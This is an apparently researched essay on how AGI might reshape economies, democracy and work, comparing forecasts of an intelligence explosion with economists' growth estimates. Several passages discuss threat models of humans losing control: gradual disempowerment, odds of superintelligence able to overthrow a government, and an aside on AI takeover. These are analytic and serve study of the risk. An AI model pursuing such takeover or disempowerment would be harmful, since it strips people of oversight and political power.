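According to the series, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies avoided the damage. Norway, a stable democracy long before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in its national fund. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The intelligence curse* objects that Norway and Congo, another of the series' examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. The objection is fair, but it applies less to Masi and Ricciuti's study, which covers many countries.

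The bigger problem with the Norway comparison is that oil never replaced the country's workers, police or soldiers. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, but not that democracy would survive if the state stopped needing its citizens. Pensioners are a more encouraging example. Most no longer work, but democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. However, they also have working relatives and decades of past contributions, which people born into a fully automated economy would not have.

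Redistribution could weaken citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people lived on state payments, the government would gain economic leverage over them just as they lost their leverage over it. It could threaten to stop paying its critics. Public funds that gave people legal ownership of shares would reduce this danger, but only while courts enforced their rights.

Companies' need for customers is a weak safeguard for generous payments, although some people hope it will lead companies to support them. If taxes on companies funded a basic income, companies as a group could earn back at most what they had paid, and only by handing over goods. Their owners would do better to keep the money and buy what they wanted for themselves.

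People could therefore realistically end up comfortable but without political power. On Forethought's podcast *ForeCast* (2026), the economist Sam Hammond discussed why states after AGI might look more like Dubai than Denmark. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder form of this relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even land, energy and food. Without an industrial explosion, the economy would be less able to meet the needs of both machines and people, so slow growth would not necessarily make the milder outcome more likely.

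### Slow change and the chance to respond

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose power without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a machine that plots against them. Companies hand decisions to AI because rivals that do so earn more, and governments automate their armies because other governments are doing it. Each step can look sensible. *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI staff prepare a recommendation overnight. If the politician ignores good advice and the result is bad, voters will want to know why. After enough such decisions, the politician is approving recommendations without really choosing.

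Harm of this kind would develop without an obvious crisis. A country might automate its tax office, then its border patrols, then most of its police, and crime might fall each time. Citizens would discover how much human officials had protected them only when a government began to abuse its power, after the officials who might have refused to help had been replaced.

But slow change gives people time to object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for treating society as a passive onlooker. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make the problem worse and hardly any that would restrain it. Jedlička expects organised resistance, like that of the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. He also expects countries to diverge, since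 the European Union's labour protections might absorb job losses better than American institutions. He suggests that the expectation of a technological singularity could cause a "social singularity", an abrupt upheaval in society, whether or not the technology arrives.

Resistance does not always succeed, and Jedlička himself says the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. His criticism is still persuasive for a world without an intelligence explosion. If the change took 20 years, Americans would vote in five presidential elections during it, whereas an intelligence explosion could begin and end between two elections.

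Workers' bargaining power might even grow for a while. If the tasks left to people were weak links, workers who did only a tenth of all tasks could stop the economy by striking. But employers could easily replace strikers whose jobs were simple to learn, because many other people would be looking for work. Workers with rare skills would have real power, but they might use it only to raise their own pay.

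Voters would therefore be wise to act early. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI tokens before they lose the incentive to do so. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow companies to pursue AGI at all. A later government can repeal early laws, but the laws would be more secure if they created institutions that many people had an interest in defending, such as a fund that paid every citizen, and if human officers kept control of the police and army.

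The decline of the English aristocracy suggests that existing elites can also lose power. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, observes in an interview that aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Today's rich and powerful can't assume that an automated economy will keep serving them, so they may have their own reasons to support limits on what machines decide.

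### How one country could outgrow the rest

Fear of falling behind other countries could make any government reluctant to slow automation. A country can pull ahead without superintelligence if its robot industry grows faster than its rivals'. If the country's output doubles every *a* years and its rivals' output doubles every *b* years, the ratio of its output to theirs doubles every 1/(1/*a* − 1/*b*) years.

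The table assumes that the leading country starts with 25 percent of world output, roughly the American share today, and doubles its output every 26 months, which is Binder's estimate after allowing for delays and consumption.

| Doubling time in the rest of the world | Leader reaches half of world output | Leader reaches 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 26 years | 77 years |
| 3 years | 12 years | 37 years |
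| 5 years | 6 years | 18 years |
| 35 years (growth of 2 percent) | 4 years | 11 years |

A small difference in how fast countries automated would matter little for decades, but a country that automated while others did not would dominate the world economy within a few years.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a more extreme case, in which growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. Suppose output follows Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output, t is time in years and k is a constant. If two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1 and k is 0.1, the larger economy goes from twice the size of the smaller one to six times its size in four years, even though both follow the same formula. This could happen without self-improving AI if robots became cheaper as factories made more of them, but not if all countries grew at the same constant rate.

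Trade makes it harder for one country to pull ahead. Countries that trade with one another grow as a single larger economy, so a leader with 25 percent of world output could face a bloc with the other 75 percent. Forethought concludes that a country or alliance would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies already have that much. But no country is self-sufficient, and having to replace essential imports such as chip machinery could greatly reduce output for a while.

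The most convincing objection to the idea that the leading country could outgrow the rest is that other countries could copy its technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the 20th century partly by adopting technology that others had invented, and rivals could take apart any robot they managed to buy. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and manual workers are. An AI model might direct workers in a German factory to build better robots, but those robots would be in Germany. Forethought thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

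That effort would be harder without an intelligence explosion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else, but only if it had a large head start in such an explosion and faced no attack or severe trade embargo. If AI levelled off near human ability, other countries would have years to catch up in software while the leader was still building factories.

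A larger economy doesn't automatically bring military dominance. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year lead in technology. Size alone doesn't have this effect today, since the American economy is about eight times as large as the British one and the two countries use much the same technology. To gain such a lead, the larger country would have to keep its inventions to itself. Even then, a smaller country with nuclear weapons could deter an attack.

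### Whether authoritarian states would have an advantage

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the race to build robots. Such states can override objections to new mines and power lines, direct investment to heavy industry, and force people to save. In Binder's calculations, household consumption lengthens the doubling time from 14 to 26 months. If a dictatorship could prevent all that extra consumption and a democracy could not, the dictatorship's economy would double in size relative to the democracy's about every two and a half years.

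That is an upper limit, because even dictators have to feed their people and reward their supporters. Democracies have also cut consumption sharply in wartime. But China already makes nearly all the world's humanoid robots, so it would start an industrial race well ahead in at least one important industry.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that democracies still have the energy, capital, talent and industrial strength to lead in building data centres. It adds that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, which makes catastrophic accidents more likely. Hidden failures could also slow growth, because a planner who punishes bad news may keep building factories that don't work, and this waste compounds as quickly as useful investment does.

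The United States might instead rely on its lead in space. In a November episode described in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Avi Parrack and Davidson discuss how SpaceX's Starship could give the country about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, and whether this could offset a Chinese lead on Earth. Rivals could respond by jamming satellites or attacking launch sites. Parrack and Davidson also discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but not use it.

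Competition between countries makes domestic politics harder because a government can tell voters that limits on automation will help its enemies, whether or not that is true. The claim is weakest for limits on home robots or police surveillance, because neither does much to help an economy build more factories.

### Household robots and free time

Robots would probably change factories before they changed most homes. Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks because it works around the clock. In a household with two hours of chores a day, valued at $30 an hour, the same robot would take about 16 months. At $200,000, the price of Agility's next model, it would take about nine years, not counting repairs and electricity. While robots were scarce, factories could outbid most families for them, although neighbours might share one.

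Cheap robots could eventually free a lot of time. Someone who works 40 hours a week and spends 14 on housework would gain 54 hours, nearly half their waking hours. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who warned in 1930 that people without a need to work would be "deprived of [their] traditional purpose". The paper also cites studies showing that jobs that are easier to automate tend to be less satisfying. Losing such a job might matter little if the income continued, but the studies used data from before generative AI, which can also do creative work.

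Much of the new free time could go to AI entertainment and companions. *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* imagines artificial friends who are witty, attentive and ask for nothing in return, but leaves open whether most people would find them irresistible. The game FarmVille made much of its money from a small group of players who spent heavily, while most people never became addicted. AI companions might similarly harm a minority seriously and affect everyone else only modestly.

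### Evidence on life without paid work

People who lose their jobs usually become unhappier, and not only because they are poorer. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before. Jahoda later argued that a job provides a daily routine, company, a shared purpose and social standing as well as pay.

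Larger studies support the link between unemployment and distress. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009) combined 237 studies that assessed people once and 87 that followed them over time. On average, 34 percent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 percent of people with jobs. Mental health tended to worsen after people lost a job and recover when they found another, so poor mental health before the job loss can't explain the whole difference. The harm was greater in countries with weak unemployment benefits.

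Retirement has less consistent effects. Using a German survey that follows the same people for many years, Clemens Hetschko and colleagues (2014) found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with life when they retired, even though their days hardly changed. This is probably because nobody expects a retired person to work. People who retired from a job reported little change. But Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore (2018) found that deaths among American men rise by about 2 percent just after they turn 62, when they can first claim a public pension and many stop working. They compared men just below and just above that age, so their result captures only immediate effects.

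Trials of cash payments test whether people stop working when they have other income. In an American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found that the larger payment reduced work by about 1.3 hours a week, and that leisure increased more than any other use of time. Recipients felt less stressed in the first year, but this improvement had faded by the second.

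Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 and let them keep the money if they found a job. They worked about six more days in a year than a comparison group. They also rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the comparison group, although fewer than a third of them answered the survey.

These trials are weak evidence about a world in which nobody's work is needed, because the payments were temporary and too small to replace a good salary, and the recipients could still look for jobs. The studies of unemployment and retirement also took place in societies where most adults worked. They suggest that secure income and freedom from stigma would help, but they can't show whether a whole society would find new routines and sources of respect.

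Sport, music and games show that people can care deeply about challenges they set themselves. Status would be harder to provide for everyone than challenges, because it depends on comparison with others. A family with a robot and excellent medical care might still feel poor beside neighbours who owned a thousand robots. Clubs, religious groups and local sports teams offer other ways to earn respect, and people would have more free time for them.

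If automation took decades, the first people to lose their jobs would be worst off. Most of their neighbours would still be working, so they would feel more unemployed than retired. Their grandchildren might grow up not expecting to work and feel no shame about it, but they would also have no experience of being needed.

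## How forecasts with and without a singularity compare

Whether people would have decades to get used to life without paid work depends on when AGI arrives and how fast AI improves afterwards. Some forecasters now expect an intelligence explosion to begin in 2027. Many economists expect the economy to grow by no more than about 4 percent a year, even if machines outperform people at most tasks.

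### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion this decade

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He thought automated researchers could then make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and that economic growth might reach 30 percent a year or more.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, turned a similar forecast into a detailed story with two endings, one where companies race ahead and one where they slow down. During 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for the intelligence explosion, but most of them thought it would probably come later. One of them wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave the explosion even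 odds, had already moved to 2028. Others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. The same author suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events had about a four-in-five chance of moving more slowly.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their dates later and then earlier again. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI's time horizons were growing faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) shortened the timelines slightly again.

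The largest change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

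Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's figures that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. Simple extrapolations of several trends now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In the runs of their forecasting model that match the 1.7 figure, the median date is February 2027.

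This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's report influenced the forecasters more than any other evidence. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Its lower estimate, which includes models from all developers, is 1.4. If AI caused 80 percent of that acceleration, as METR guesses, AI alone would have made progress only about 1.3 times as fast. A forecast that moves by a year or more after one report could easily move back after the next.

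Other forecasters have shortened their timelines too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Dwarkesh Patel spent the past year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities that most jobs require, but he expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

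Even some well-known sceptics take an early intelligence explosion seriously. In a November debate, Ege Erdil put the chance of one before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil expects a slow transition, with a median date of 2040 for full automation.

### Nesov's scenario: robots first, takeoff later

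Vladimir Nesov's *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes how AGI could arrive around 2030 but an intelligence explosion might not follow until the 2040s. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.

Nesov notes that language models generate text 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a person but learn a difficult new skill only when a company trains the next model. Nesov expects AI to take over this process between 2028 and 2032. It would find gaps in its own abilities, create practice tasks and ways to grade them, and then train a new model. Such a system could eventually learn any job, so Nesov counts it as AGI. But each round would still take weeks or months, mostly spent waiting for the chips to finish training.

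More chips would shorten each round, but Nesov expects growth in computing power to slow at this time. From about 2028, chipmakers would run short of skilled workers and of the machines that print the finest circuits. By about 2032, the loss of retired chips would begin to offset the supply of new ones. The next thousandfold increase in computing power would not come until robots were available.

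| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| AI automates the building of new models | 2028–2032 |
| Robots become useful for most kinds of work | 2030–2034 |
| The robot industry can support as much chip production as human industry | 2034–2039 |
| Computing power has grown about a thousandfold | 2044–2050 |

Once robots are useful, existing industry spends three to five years converting to make them, much as chipmakers and builders reorganised around AI after ChatGPT. Robots then build more robots and factories, and industrial capacity doubles about once a year, growing roughly a thousandfold in a decade. With a thousand times as much computing power, a training run that once took three months might take about two hours, and slow-learning AI could do centuries of research in months. It would find better ways to learn, setting off an intelligence explosion, probably between 2040 and 2045 and, in Nesov's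 view, certainly by 2050.

Nesov presents this as an upper limit on how long an explosion could take, because someone could discover a better learning method at any time. In a reply to readers, Nesov gives a 50 percent chance of takeoff by 2032, before the slowdown in computing. Nesov also says takeoff will come by 2060 unless a ban, a pause or some other disruption prevents it.

The conversion stage fits the estimates of Denain and Rivière, who thought factories could make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year about three years after robots became capable. The later dates are less certain. At Binder's more cautious doubling time of 26 months, the ten doublings needed for a thousandfold increase in computing power would take almost 22 years and finish between 2056 and 2061. Training might also speed up by much less than a thousandfold, since some steps can't start until others finish.

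The slowdown in computing is also disputable. One reader argued that chipmakers would expand to meet demand and that Google's chips and Chinese manufacturers could fill any gap left by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Nesov replied that transistors no longer shrink much, so total output depends mainly on the number of machines that print chips. Another reader expected investors to fund mass production of robots before it was profitable, as they had done with AI chips, so every later stage would come sooner.

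The scenario's weakest assumption is that AGI would search for new learning methods for a decade or more without finding one. Chan and colleagues estimated that one company's chips could do the work of roughly 20 million researchers. Nesov thinks slow-learning AI would have little advantage over people at this kind of invention, because every unfamiliar problem would require new rounds of training. Nesov may be right, but it would be surprising if the equivalent of so many researchers made so little difference.

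### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and 401 members of the public. Economists gave a 14 percent chance to the "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. Under that scenario, their median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s was 3.5 percent, compared with 4 percent among superforecasters, 4.5 percent among the public and 5.3 percent among the AI professionals.

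Across the expert groups, the forecast under rapid progress was about 4 percent. The experts also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. They attributed about half of that decline, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

These growth rates are hard to reconcile with the scenario unless adoption takes decades. By the late 2040s, machines would have been able to help in any home or factory as cheaply and reliably as a person for almost 20 years. The researchers did remind respondents that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay adoption. The respondents were also very uncertain, with the AI professionals' typical range for annual growth in the late 2040s running from 2.3 to 9.3 percent.

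Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios for 2030. In the modest scenario, US growth reaches 2.4 percent and unemployment is 3.9 percent; in the substantial one, the figures are 5.4 and 4.6 percent; and in the extreme one, 15.4 and 11.9 percent. Much of the difference between scenarios comes from multiplying the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of those tasks for which people use it.

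| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Median US adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% | 18% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +8% |
| Employment in cognitive jobs | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% | −4% |

The last column comes from a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They expected AI to affect almost as many tasks as in the extreme scenario, but they expected slower adoption and thought only about half of AI use would replace workers rather than assist them. About 30 percent of them expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to at least halve the time.

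The model leaves out advances in robotics, stops in 2030 and cannot generate a singularity. It therefore shows how fast an economy might grow when AI automates much of today's office work, but not whether an explosion would follow.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two imagined economies between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people, while in "Agent World" it can replace both workers and researchers, and its owners can copy it. Across 1,000 simulations, growth averages 2 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World, compared with 1.8 percent without AI.

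Agent World's median growth rate is 4.6 percent, which is lower than its average because a few simulations with explosive growth raise the average. Those simulations raise average output even more. On average, Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's in 2045, but at the median growth rates it would be only about 65 percent larger. When AI makes up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, growth by 2045 is at least 25 percentage points faster than in Tool World.

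The result depends most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can support, and Sytsma lets this number vary a thousandfold because there is no direct evidence of its value. The model also puts no limit on electricity. Its average result is therefore a poor guide to what would happen, but the simulations show that AGI is compatible with anything from ordinary to explosive growth.

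Published forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth fall into two groups. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points. The other two are Korinek and Suh's 18 points and the 30 points from Epoch AI's GATE model. Erdil, the GATE paper's lead author, has said he does not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

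Acemoglu's low estimate of 0.07 points a year rests on a few assumptions. He assumed that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He also assumed that AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by 27 percent. Since labour makes up a little over half of all costs, the total gain is about 0.7 percent over ten years. Even if companies automated every task with the same savings, the formula would give a gain of only about 15 percent, or 1.4 percent a year. An AGI that worked for a tenth of a person's wage would save far more than 27 percent, so the method is unsuited to forecasting the effects of AGI. The International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank used the same method for Europe, so their low estimates are not independent evidence.

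Cunningham has argued that forecasters disagree mainly about whether very capable AI will arrive. Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite from a survey in which experts disagreed about growth even when they all considered the same AI. Both can be right. The published estimates differ largely because the forecasters had different kinds of AI in mind, but the survey shows that they would still disagree about growth if they agreed on the AI.

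### The main forecasts in one table

| Forecast | When AGI arrives | What happens next | Fastest growth | Employment | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | About 2027 | Superintelligence soon after | 30% a year or more | No figure | Automated research speeds itself up |
| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Recursive self-improvement | No figure | AI can do all white-collar work | The recent acceleration continues |
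| Nesov's late scenario | 2028–2032 | Robot economy, then an intelligence explosion by 2050 | Industry doubles every year | No figure | AI learns only through retraining |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Not by 2030 | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work | 15.4% in 2030 | 11.9% unemployment | Companies adopt AI quickly |
| Sytsma, Agent World | From 2026–2030 | AI agents multiply and do research | 5.8% a year on average | No figure | How many agents a chip can run |
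| Karger and colleagues, rapid scenario | By 2030 (14% chance, according to economists) | Gradual adoption | About 4% | 55% of adults in the labour force by 2050 | Adoption takes decades |

Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, with growth of 2.5 percent in 2075, would come below all of these. Most of the forecasts that include AGI put its arrival between 2027 and 2032, so they differ more about its effects than its timing. But the economists consider an early date unlikely, while the forecasters who expect an explosion treat it as the normal case.

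Forecasters who predict a singularity say little about employment. They concentrate on whether people could control superintelligent AI, and they consider unemployment a secondary problem. Economists study employment, but most of their models cannot represent AI that improves itself.

### The bet on 15 percent growth

Benjamin Moll doubts that growth will reach double digits and has bet money against it. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed in August, William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US output per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win.

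The fast-growth side has staked $60,000 against $240,000. MacAskill stands to lose $10,000 to Moll or win $40,000, while Albanie and Cohen each stand to lose $25,000 to Ho or win $100,000. At these four-to-one odds, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if it has a 20 percent chance of winning. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

The terms require inflation-adjusted output per person in some quarter to be at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter a year or more earlier, so recovering from a deep recession isn't enough. They count only humans as population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

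MacAskill's side would just barely win under the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. They measure growth in logarithms, so their 15.4 percent is an ordinary increase of 16.6 percent, or about 16 percent per person. Moll would probably win under Nesov's late scenario, even though it ends in an intelligence explosion, because its robot industry becomes large only between 2034 and 2039. Moll would also win if growth were 10 percent a year from 2027 to 2033, which would nearly double output. A win for Moll's side would therefore not show that AGI had little effect.

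The odds are an imperfect guide to what the bettors believe. If growth exploded, MacAskill's side would be paid when people were already much richer, or when an AI takeover had made money useless. They may therefore put the chance of explosive growth well above 20 percent. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sides with Moll but treats the disagreement as genuine.

Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an older bet with a later deadline. Matthew Barnett bet Ted Sanders, also at four to one, that world output or world energy consumption would rise at least 30 percent above its previous yearly peak by January 2043. The energy condition is useful because it could capture explosive industrial growth that barely showed up in GDP.

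### Which forecasters have been wrong so far

Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

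Todd predicted faster progress than most people did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025, he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, until about 2054. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The public still seems cautious. In the August survey by Korinek and colleagues, 40 percent of American adults said that AI would never make a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

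Some forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median respondent in one survey predicted a FrontierMath score of 40 percent for the end of that year, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Respondents to the same survey underestimated the score on a test of cybersecurity skills by 20 percentage points. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, predicting 88 percent when the actual score was 81 percent.

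*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Todd cites a more recent estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the story, which still makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. It underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

Predictions about the wider economy have been much more accurate. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. This supports economists who think that new abilities take a long time to change the economy. But it doesn't test their claims about AGI, because no AI can yet do most jobs. Todd's results are a good reason to expect AGI sooner, but they don't show how fast the economy would grow afterwards.

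### Why ordinary growth can't rule out a later singularity

Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano proposed in 2018 calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would bring far faster growth than the world has ever seen.

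The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually and still fail this test, because it might have little effect on GDP until it was about to transform the economy. A reply, evidently by Christiano, gives a simple example. If AI can replace people completely, total output is the output of AI plus the output of people. If AI's output triples every year while people's stays the same, world output first doubles in a single year when AI goes from matching people's output to producing three times as much. Total output will also have roughly doubled over the four years before that, so this case lies on the border between slow and fast.

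If AI's output grows faster, less of the effect is visible in advance. The table gives world economic growth in the years before output first doubles.

| AI's output each year | Four years before | Three years before | Two years before | One year before | Doubling year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 2% | 7% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Grows fivefold | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| Grows tenfold | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 100% |

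With tenfold growth, AI adds only 1 percent to output two years before the economy doubles, which statisticians could easily attribute to something else.

AI would probably raise output earlier than the table implies, because it makes people more productive before it can replace them. New chips and large experiments also take time, and investment in AI can't keep multiplying forever. These effects favour a slow takeoff. But far fewer people work in AI research than in the economy as a whole, so AI equivalent to a few million workers could greatly speed up AI research while adding almost nothing to world output. The reply's author raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, mostly for cases close to the border between fast and slow. He put the chance of a truly abrupt jump below 10 percent.

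Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further in published debates with Christiano in 2021. He argued that economic growth might look normal until the end, partly because regulation and slow institutions would keep AI out of much of the economy. That would make GDP almost useless as a warning. His view requires AI to become superintelligent before companies find many profitable uses for earlier versions, and the rapid growth of AI revenue is some evidence against it.

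By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $100 billion a year, according to Todd, or roughly 0.1 percent of world output. If this were AI's whole output and it tripled every year, AI would match the rest of the world economy in a little over six years, though the trend may well break before then. Even if the trend held, AI would add only about 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year and 0.6 in the second, so the growth figures for 2027 and 2028 would look ordinary.

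Slow growth in 2026 is therefore evidence that no explosion has reached the wider economy yet, but only weak evidence about the 2030s. In Nesov's late scenario, growth might stay unremarkable until robots become useful. According to the long reply, the main question is how much revenue AI will earn before it becomes transformative. If that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, a slow takeoff would be very likely. Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, which would be a much faster path because AI companies' revenue would probably still be in the hundreds of billions.
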